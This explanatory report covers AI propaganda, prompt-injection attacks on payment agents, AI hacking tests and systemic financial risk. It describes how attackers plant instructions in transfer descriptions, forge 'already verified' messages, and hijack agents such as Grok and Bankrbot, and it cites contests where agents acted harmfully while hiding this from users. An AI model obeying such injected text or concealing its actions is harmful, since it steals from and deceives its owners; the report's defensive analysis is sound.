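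Rulers who control chatbots could use the same weakness to stay in power. The reassuring results from Velez and colleagues depend partly on users being free to leave a chatbot they find biased and independent researchers being free to test it. Neither protection works where a government permits only approved chatbots and jails its critics. Such a government could also have its chatbots argue openly and often, which was about ten times as effective as hints in the experiment. Even in a democracy, a few companies decide which positions their models will argue for, and this could give them considerable power, according to the study of expert persuaders.

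But AI can also help people correct errors. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Chatbots persuade mostly by supplying facts, so a country where people often consult accurate chatbots might become better informed. The overall effect depends on who runs the chatbots people use and how accurate those chatbots are, and the persuasion experiments cannot predict either.

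The accumulative argument is also very hard to test. Researchers can compare two groups of voters, but they cannot compare two otherwise identical countries, one with ten years of AI propaganda and one without. Trust in news and government was falling in many places before chatbots existed, partly because of economic trouble and real misconduct by officials. Nobody knows where the critical threshold is, so a decade without a collapse would not refute the theory. Researchers could still look for earlier signs, such as false beliefs lasting longer after reporters disprove them, or people increasingly misjudging what their neighbours think.

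Kasirzadeh's argument, even if right, is not a reason for developers to put propaganda ahead of security. Repeated payment failures, leaks of private data and thefts by hijacked agents could also weaken people's trust in institutions. The argument is a reason to take both kinds of harm seriously even when each incident is small, but it doesn't show which kind would bring a society to the threshold first.

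## How AI agents that handle money can be attacked

Propaganda does little harm until people act on it, but an attack on an AI agent can do harm without anyone being persuaded to act. If the agent already has permission to spend its owner's money, a thief may only need to put an instruction where the agent will read it.

### Prompt injection, step by step

The security company Blue41 demonstrated prompt injection on the AI assistant of Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes the attack. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and writes an instruction to the AI in the transfer's description field. When the victim later asks the assistant to show recent transactions, the assistant passes the records to its language model along with the question, and the model may treat the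 description as an instruction. In the demonstration, this produced a phishing message, which tries to trick the reader into giving away money or passwords. The message appeared in the bank's own app, where customers have good reason to trust what they read.

Blue41 sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them. But Willison described the same weakness, which is that the model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's text.

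In Bunq's case, the attacker would still have had to fool the customer. An agent that can make payments removes this obstacle because it acts with its owner's permissions. The bank receives an order with the correct credentials from the customer's authorised agent, and cannot tell from the order that a stranger was behind it.

A user who asks a chatbot for racist abuse is misusing the model, and the wording of the request often gives the purpose away. In a prompt injection, by contrast, the user is the victim, and the attacker's request may look ordinary. A stranger could steal money with the instruction "Pay this invoice", which would be harmless coming from the owner. To resist, a model has to work out where an instruction came from, and a list of forbidden subjects doesn't help with that.

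An agent that pays bills has to take the amount and the account number from the bill, so developers can't solve the problem by telling agents to ignore everything that strangers write. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on rules for agents' actions, describes a common test in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill, but the file that should contain the bill has an instruction to make a different payment. The agent has to use the file without following that instruction.

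Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a thief who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and after 1,000 attempts success is nearly certain. This is why Willison considers blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. An attacker who repeats a failed trick will probably fail again, but one who learns from failures may have better odds than those given here.

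### How often attacks succeed

The largest recent measurement comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from late 2025. In each scenario, an agent was doing a harmless job, such as sorting email or fixing software, and the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final report to the user.

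Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

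Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on what attackers could do with a single message, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real thief would usually have to guess. For payments, though, the contest's requirement of secrecy was too strict, since a thief who receives money that the bank cannot recall may not care whether the owner finds out afterwards. Without that requirement, the most robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16%.

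The competition also supports the critics' fear that one attack could work on many systems. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models in the contest between 44% and 81% of the time. A single template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. However, some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so a thief could not count on an attack working against every copy.

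Later tests give a wide range of figures, partly because they use different attacks and models. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks through email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model, and other routes often worked better. In *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded on average, though the models included the older GPT-4o-mini. Attacks also cut that model's success on ordinary tasks from 77.5% to 62.6%, so a shop could lose money even to a failed attack if its agent stopped filling orders properly.

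The newest models are probably harder to hijack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a test of agents that controlled cryptocurrency wallets, two Claude models ignored a false invoice and a fake investment pool, but both proposed a deposit to a fraudulent service they found in a project's documentation. The test had only 20 runs, and the researchers told the agents that no real money was involved, which may have affected how careful they were.

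A much larger payment test used attacks that people had written for prize money. For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 attempts to make an agent at a simulated bank break its payment rules, and replayed them on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Where the rules allowed payment only to approved recipients, money went to someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about one in 550. Five models never made a forbidden payment. In 112 of the 140 runs, the attacker forged a message that made it look as though the bank had already verified the recipient. This trick worked on seven models, but not on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

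These attackers spoke to the agent directly, so the test does not measure how well agents resist instructions hidden in web pages. It may also understate the danger, because people wrote the attacks for an earlier agent and couldn't adapt them to each new model.

### Markets of AI buyers and sellers

Sellers can also exploit agents by getting them to buy the wrong thing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by Microsoft researchers, studies this in a simulated market. Some agents acted for customers and others for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

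Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase with

U = V × F − P,

where V is what the customer would gain from a suitable purchase, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $11 on average, V is $22. An agent that finds it for $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating earns its customer $12. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses $10.

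Some businesses then cheated in their descriptions of themselves. They invented awards or happy customers, or spread scare stories about their competitors. Others used mild or forceful prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attack. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although forceful injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were easy to manipulate, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business. Fake awards and reviews also worked well on the two small models.

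Every model also had a less obvious weakness, which was that it tended to accept the first offer it received. Agents did this in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and market, and hardly ever chose the third offer. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first was typically worth 10 to 30 times as much as replying last. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the best at resisting manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A seller could profit from this by answering quickly, without using hidden instructions or lies.

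When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 4% with GPT-4o. These models are now old, and the agents could not learn from earlier purchases, so the figures may not apply to current products.

Newer models still make costly mistakes with money. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested 12 models in November on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three models completed 79 of the tasks without a payment or budget error, but nine fell for a seller's trap at least once. The most common traps were charging twice and quoting more than the list price. The test also had agents buy data to answer research questions. Across both parts, estimated waste ranged from $21 per $100 spent for Claude Fable 5.2 to about $71 for GPT-6 Luna. These estimates include the cost of running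 the model and of poor answers, so they are not fraud rates.

A signed budget does little to stop an agent from accepting a bad deal, as in the shoe example. Avoiding bad deals requires a better buying agent or a market where offers are easier to compare.

### Stronger attackers

A thief can also break into the company that runs the agent. Someone who controls the company's network may be able to change its agents' instructions or spending limits. AI that is good at hacking therefore threatens automated payments even if no agent is ever tricked by a hidden message.

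GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its risk framework. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

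Independent tests support the rating. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and without planting a way in. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

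Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs of the test, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. A criminal gang could afford thousands of attempts at these prices.

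But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A bank would have staff looking for intruders and could cut off an attack that took 15 hours. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top category.

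The speed of change matters more to the critics' argument than any single score. In eight months, the institute's results went from a model that sometimes beat a weak network to models that always beat a strong one. Defenders can use the same abilities to find their own weaknesses first, but many companies are slow to fix what they find. Another month of security work, S′ in the formula, has therefore probably become more valuable this year.

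### Defences and what they cost

Training models to resist prompt injection helps, but Dziemian and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough. They point out that attackers who adapt their methods have broken defences that were earlier reported to stop every attack. The alternative is to assume that an agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and to limit the damage it can do when that happens.

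The simplest safeguard is to limit an agent's permissions by giving it a small budget, a short list of approved recipients or no power to pay at all. The defence in *NOMOS* blocks any payment unless the user has named the recipient or has paid that recipient before. An attacker cannot get round this rule with clever wording, because the rule does not depend on wording. But it also lets through an unwanted payment to a known recipient, even if the agent has put the user's private data in the message field. An agent that may pay only familiar sellers can still handle rent and electricity, but it is much less useful for finding a bargain at an unfamiliar shop.

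A second defence separates trusted from untrusted text. For example, one model could plan the purchase using only the owner's request, while another model that cannot take actions reads the web pages and passes back only a price and a delivery date. A hidden instruction might corrupt those values, but it could not add a new payment to the plan. The drawback is that an agent with a fixed plan may have to stop and ask the owner if a page shows that the shoes are sold out but a newer version is available.

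Payment authorisation checks an agent's decision to pay before any money moves. The signed mandates in Google's payment standard work this way, and Uchibeke tested a similar check by replaying the same attacks with and without it. The agents made 140 forbidden payments without the check and none in 69,297 runs with it. The check still let 25,370 permitted payments through and did not noticeably slow the agents.

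That result is impressive, but Uchibeke's company makes the check. The test included no ordinary customers, so it couldn't measure how often the check would stop a payment someone wanted. The check confirmed only that a recipient was on the approved list, not that the recipient was owed money, so a dishonest supplier on the list could still get an agent to pay a false invoice.

Ordinary code seems better suited to checking transactions than a second language model. *Proof-Gated Signing* reports that a fixed list of approved recipients blocked the deposit to the fraudulent service, while both versions of a checker built on a language model let it through. An attacker's story can mislead a language model, but it doesn't change which account numbers are on the list.

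The last defence is human approval, which makes sense for large or unusual payments. But an owner who has to approve every purchase gains little from having an agent, and one who receives 50 requests a day will probably stop reading them. Approval also fails if the owner sees only the agent's summary, since a hijacked agent can describe a theft as a routine bill. The payment standard's "trusted surface" avoids this by showing the details on a screen that no language model controls. The agent must also have no access to the approval channel. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports research in which agents with that access got past their owners' limits.

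Payment companies, banks and agent developers build most of these defences, and the work requires software engineers more than experts in language models. If a model developer moved its whole hate speech team to security, a badly designed payment app could still be vulnerable to theft.

### Losses so far

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a theft involving Grok and Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital token that gave the wallet wider permissions. The attacker then asked Grok to decode a message containing a hidden payment order. Grok passed the order on to Bankrbot, which sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. A fixed limit on the amount or the recipient could have stopped the payment, whatever the message said.

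A larger loss was reported as an error and apparently involved no attack. A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency, and the agent sent all of its tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. The incident belongs more to operational safety than to security, though a spending cap would have prevented this loss too.

Criminals are trying to attack AI agents that handle money. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). The discovery of these websites does not show that any agent has paid.

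Much of the other alarming news concerns demonstrations or forecasts. The Bunq attack was a test, and so were four successful attacks on agents that different research teams published within ten days in July. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces the four to one shared flaw. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports six large banks' warning about fraud that could happen involving shopping agents.

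A theft of $150,000 does much less harm than Grok's sexualised images did in 11 days. Actual losses may be higher, because owners may not notice a well-hidden theft and companies have little reason to publicise one. But few people let agents pay without approval yet, and cryptocurrency wallets are unusually easy to rob because nobody can reverse the payment. The critics' case for more security work depends on how many people let agents handle their money in the next few years, and on whether companies build the checks before that happens.

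RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December commentary from a British defence and security institute, argues that regulation has not caught up with fraud that deceives an AI agent instead of its owner. If the owner bears the loss, the companies best able to prevent this fraud will have less reason to spend money on preventing it.

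## How AI failures could spread through the financial system

Thefts from individual shopping agents are unlikely to cause a systemic financial failure. The greater danger is that many institutions fail at the same moment, or that one failure causes the next. This could happen without an attacker, for example if several banks relied on the same faulty model or thousands of trading programs sold at once.

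### Ten banks and one model

Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance per year of a serious model failure, such as a lending model that badly underestimates how many borrowers will default. If each bank has its own model and the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k banks have a failure in a given year is

C(10, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks from ten. For k = 5, this comes to about 7 in 10 million. Six or more failures are so unlikely that including them hardly changes the figure.

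Now suppose all ten banks buy the same model. It still has a 2% chance of failing each year, but any failure affects all ten banks. The chance of five or more failures together is now 2%, about 27,000 times higher. The expected number of failures is still 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year.

| | Ten separate models | One shared model | One better shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure at each bank | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
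| Expected failures per year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 18% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.00007% | 2% | 0.5% |

The last column shows why even careful banks might choose to share a model. Sharing cuts each bank's own risk by three-quarters, yet makes a mass failure thousands of times more likely than with separate models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how firms can manage their own risks well and still endanger the system together, because they lack the information or the incentive to consider their combined effect.

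Banks also get less warning when they share a model. With separate models, some bank has a failure every five or six years on average, and the others can learn from it. When all the banks use the same model, 98 out of 100 years pass without a failure, so everyone may come to trust it too much.

The figure of 27,000 compares probabilities, not harm. If harm grows with the square of the number of banks affected, so that one failure does 1 unit of harm and ten together do 100, the expected harm is about 0.24 units a year with separate models and 2 units with a shared one. That is still a large increase, a little over eight times, even though each bank's individual risk hasn't changed.

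Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes, because two banks with the same model may give it different data and instructions, and their staff may catch different mistakes. But if a fault they all share accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of each bank's 2% risk, the chance of five or more failures is about 0.1%, more than 1,000 times the chance if failures were independent. Buying from different developers may not remove the shared risk. In Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, attacks that worked on one developer's model often worked on its competitors' models too.

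The Bank of England describes a scenario in which a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The Bank found that the use of AI in managing credit risk was still at an early stage overall. However, about half of the firms in a 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used. Such firms would probably be slow to notice a fault they shared with their competitors.

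### Trading programs that sell together

Herding, in which many firms or agents make the same move at once, can happen without AI. When war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, some hedge funds sold similar positions in British government bonds at the same time. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), hedge funds cut their net borrowing against these bonds by £19 billion, or 21%. Their selling added to the sharp moves in bond prices, though the market kept working.

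AI could make herding more common. In a November speech, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways (Barr, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes, 2026). A flaw common to those models, or false data fed to them, could then disrupt a whole market. But Barr also said that traders did not yet use generative AI widely for autonomous trading.

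Trading programs much simpler than modern AI have already amplified a market shock. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 9% below its previous close, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint reconstruction of the crash that autumn.

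They found that a large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly tried to resell them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

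An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange that listed the contracts then paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the contracts' price began to recover. Individual shares had no such pause. As many automated traders withdrew, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal about 15 minutes later, and regulators soon introduced pauses for individual shares.

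The timing suggests that the pause helped, although nobody can know what would have happened without it. The trouble in shares also shows that a safeguard in one market may not protect another. The flash crash did no lasting damage to the wider economy, so it does not meet the financial definition of systemic risk. It is evidence that programs can amplify a shock, but not that doing so would cause a banking crisis.

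An AI agent might do better than the 2010 program, since it could notice that the price was collapsing and stop selling. But if thousands of agents noticed the collapse and all stopped buying, the fall could get worse. To study such behaviour, the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank are letting agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The tests focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse, according to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

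*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches for AI. These would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a collapse. A pause gives people time to notice that a price is wrong, but it would do little good if the low price were correct, for instance because a bank's loans had gone bad.

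Herding matters for the critics' argument because it isn't a security failure. Agents can herd without being hijacked, and protecting them from prompt injection would not make them behave less alike. Exchanges can pause trading and regulators can watch for similar positions, but an engineer who moves from hate speech work to agent security would contribute little to either.

### A few suppliers

Banks can also fail together because they depend on the same company. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, identified this as a key weakness in 2024. It returned to financial firms' reliance on a few suppliers a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). According to the Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*, the three largest cloud providers hold 73% of financial firms' AI infrastructure.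 This figure doesn't measure how many firms would have to stop serving customers if one provider failed, since some could switch to another supplier or do without AI for a day.

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Breeden cites the incident, which involved no attacker, as a warning that repairs can cause disruption too. More security work can therefore increase systemic risk if suppliers rush out changes that many firms install at the same time.

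Britain has a legal regime for supervising suppliers that are critical to finance, but in April 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the regime's powers were "sitting unused". The committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the regime before the end of the year. According to Bruce, a minister replied that the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026 on which suppliers to include, but would not name the companies it was considering.

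Breeden has suggested preparing for failures as well as trying to prevent them. One idea is to let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine planned for in a programme it launched in 2022. Another is to require the most important firms to have completely separate backup systems, or to be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from nothing. These measures would help whatever the cause of the failure, which is a big advantage because nobody knows whether the next one will come from a hacker or a bad update.

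### One flaw in many firms

Banks with different suppliers may still use the same software somewhere in their systems. If an attacker finds a flaw in it, the same method may work against all of them. AI that is good at finding such flaws could therefore make simultaneous attacks on several banks more likely.

According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May, and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Someone has to check each reported flaw, write a fix and test it, and every bank that uses the software then has to install the fix without breaking anything else.

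The Bank describes three scenarios for what could follow:

- **Defenders stay ahead.** Banks and suppliers fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. The work is a constant strain, and banks come to depend on a few AI companies for their defence.
- **Shared suppliers fail.** Large banks protect themselves well, but an attack or emergency shutdown at a smaller supplier, or in telecoms or energy, disrupts many firms at once.
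- **Attackers get ahead.** The number of known but unfixed flaws rises sharply. Attackers exploit similar flaws at several firms, and the disruption spreads through payments, trading and the systems that complete trades.

The last scenario requires AI to become much better at attacks, criminals to get access to it quickly, and firms to adapt too slowly. The AI Security Institute's December results suggest that AI is closer to that level of skill than it was when the Bank wrote in July, although the test network had no active defenders. On criminals' access, the Bank cites evidence that models anyone can download may be only four to eight months behind the best private ones, and that the safeguards on these downloadable models are often easy to remove.

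It is harder to judge whether firms will adapt too slowly. Smaller firms often have fewer security staff and less money for rapid repairs. An AI developer can help by finding flaws before attackers do, reporting them privately and limiting who can use its best hacking models. This could protect thousands of firms, which supports the critics' belief that security work has a high marginal value. But its value is limited if banks don't install the fixes.

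### Faster bank runs

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay all of them at once. Suppose it has L in cash and can raise R more per hour by borrowing or selling assets. If customers withdraw W over T hours, at a steady rate, the bank can pay them only if

L + R × T ≥ W.

A bank might have $10 billion in cash and be able to raise another $1 billion an hour. If customers withdraw $30 billion over 24 hours, the bank has $34 billion available and survives. If AI agents withdraw the same $30 billion in one hour, it has only $11 billion and fails. The bank fails because it has less time to raise cash, even though its loans are no worse and its customers want no more money than before.

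Barr warned in November that AI agents could cause bank runs by moving deposits automatically when they notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank. EconoTimes reports his concern that banks and regulators would have less time to respond. Deposit insurance reassures customers who fear losing their savings, but it gives an agent no reason to turn down a better rate elsewhere, so a run could begin without anyone panicking.

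Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told US regulators in June that they were not prepared for an AI bank run. According to Banking Dive, he said that with AI agents, Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds. The bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. But it had already lost heavily on its investments, and most of its deposits were too large to be fully insured, so agents might have sped up the run without causing it.

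A bank run driven by AI agents is still hypothetical. Experts interviewed by Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, think that technical obstacles and customers' inertia will prevent agents from moving everyone's deposits any time soon. Inertia may offer less protection than it seems to, since a customer who would never bother to compare banks might let an agent do it. A few customers with large balances could also be enough to cause a run if they delegated this decision, so the number of users alone is a poor measure of the danger.

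According to Barr, major banks had already found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the bank could verify, or without confirmation that the actions matched the customers' instructions. This does not show that the agents were malicious, or that they moved enough money to threaten a bank.

Barr's proposed protections include checking that the customer has consented to a specific action and placing technical limits on what an agent can do, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). These resemble the signed mandates and spending limits that protect agents from thieves, so work on payment security would also help protect against bank runs. But consent checks would not stop a run by agents whose owners had told them to find the best rate. Daily limits on each agent's transfers would slow such a run.

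### What the authorities think now

On 27 March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, including agents, "in a manner that would present systemic risk". It added that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly, because firms intended to use the technology more.

The Committee was judging how financial firms, rather than attackers, use AI. By July, it thought advances in AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from hacking and operational failures. But it found that trading firms used autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk tasks. In November, it warned that wider use of autonomous AI could amplify market volatility and cash shortages, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

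The FSB has similar priorities. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned G20 governments about AI in an August letter, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). In its summary of the letter, the FSB (2026) calls AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern. Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of models, and asked financial firms to ensure they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. The FSB thus agrees with the critics that security is important, though its summary does not compare security with work on hate speech or propaganda.

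The FSB's proposals for financial firms are voluntary. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for comment in June, lists 12 practices, including testing models in proportion to the risk, keeping people in effective control, practising for AI-related cyberattacks and managing dependence on suppliers. The final report, published in October, also has 12 practices, according to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The draft presents the practices as a menu, not an international standard. They may make individual firms safer, but ten banks could each follow them and still choose the same model, because no bank can easily see how many competitors depend on the same supplier.

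The draft's evidence on adoption supports the Bank's cautious judgement. Banks were quickly adding AI to internal operations and risk management but were more careful about using it for core financial decisions involving customers. The FSB drew on surveys and discussions with the industry, which show what firms are doing but not what would happen in a crisis.

The European Central Bank published its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) in November with a special study by Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption*. In the review's foreword, the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warns about heavy reliance on a small group of suppliers. He also warns of another form of systemic risk, because the share prices of AI companies depend on very ambitious profit expectations and these companies are taking on more debt. If investors lost confidence, funds might have to sell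 other assets to repay their customers, and losses could reach banks through their links with those funds.

The reliance on a few suppliers and the rising debt are observed facts, but the wave of forced selling is hypothetical. A fall in AI shares could cause a financial crisis even if every AI system worked perfectly. Neither content safety nor AI security work would do much to prevent such a crisis, so critics can't cite all of AI's systemic risk as a reason to move engineers from content safety to security.

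### How AI may reduce the risk

AI also helps to protect the financial system. In the 2024 survey cited by the Bank of England, 64% of firms used or planned to use AI to detect fraud, and 62% to improve their cybersecurity. The FSB says firms have reported faster and more accurate checks on customers' identities, and warns that a firm without AI may be less able to control fraud. These benefits go mostly to individual firms and don't show that a crisis has become less likely. Breeden suggests central banks could use AI agents to look for weaknesses across the system, perhaps with a simulated copy of it, but this is still an idea.

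The strongest evidence concerns software repairs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, around 20 times its usual number. The Bank of England cites this as an example of what AI can do for defenders. When a supplier fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix in time, an attacker can no longer use that flaw against all of them. But publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw and then attack firms that have not installed it. The same AI tools could make a bank safer or less safe, depending on whether it installs the fix before an attacker works out how to use the flaw.

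## How false content becomes a financial threat

A false message can also move markets if enough people act on it before anyone corrects it. False content has cost people money, sometimes a great deal, but the methods developers use against hateful or political content would have stopped few of the lies behind those losses. This weakens an argument that defenders of content safety may make against their critics, that work against lies protects banks because a lie can cause a bank run.

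### From a message to a trade

Suppose someone posts that an oil company's main refinery is on fire. Accounts with many followers repeat the post, and trading programs detect it. According to The Conversation's *The market moves before Trump posts*, such programs process a public statement within seconds and trade on it a few seconds later. The share price falls, and other programs sell because it is falling. Then the company says there is no fire. Traders who believe the denial buy the cheaper shares, which pushes the price back up.

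A customer who knows that a rumour about a bank is false may still withdraw their money, because other customers may believe it and their withdrawals could leave the bank without cash. A denial therefore has to convince customers that others won't rush to withdraw, as well as that the bank is sound. Denials may not fully work on investors either. The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) suggests that people may keep acting on a market story after they learn that it is false.

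AI agents could make withdrawals faster. OSFI's *FIFAI II* reports on a workshop that Canada's banking regulator and its partners held for more than 50 experts in October 2025. It warns that company deposits may become less stable if agents that manage companies' cash respond to social media rumours. Barr's fear of agents that withdraw money at a sign of trouble therefore also applies to invented trouble. A defence that removes hidden instructions would let a rumour through, because the rumour contains none and the agent is doing what its owner wants on the basis of a false fact.

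### Four false reports

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a large American news agency, posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that phishing attempts on the agency's corporate network preceded the hack. The Associated Press (2013) issued a correction at 1:12. By then share and oil prices had dropped, and traders had moved money into US government bonds.

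On 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared a picture of smoke beside a building and said it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was probably AI-made. The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* reports that the account @Deltaone shared it at 10:06 a.m. and that the Russian state broadcaster RT also shared it. Trading algorithms picked up the false news, according to Editorji's *False Pentagon explosion triggers market dip, raises AI Concerns*. The local fire department denied the story shortly before 10:30. The fact-checker Tom Kertscher noted that the building in the picture wasn't the Pentagon.

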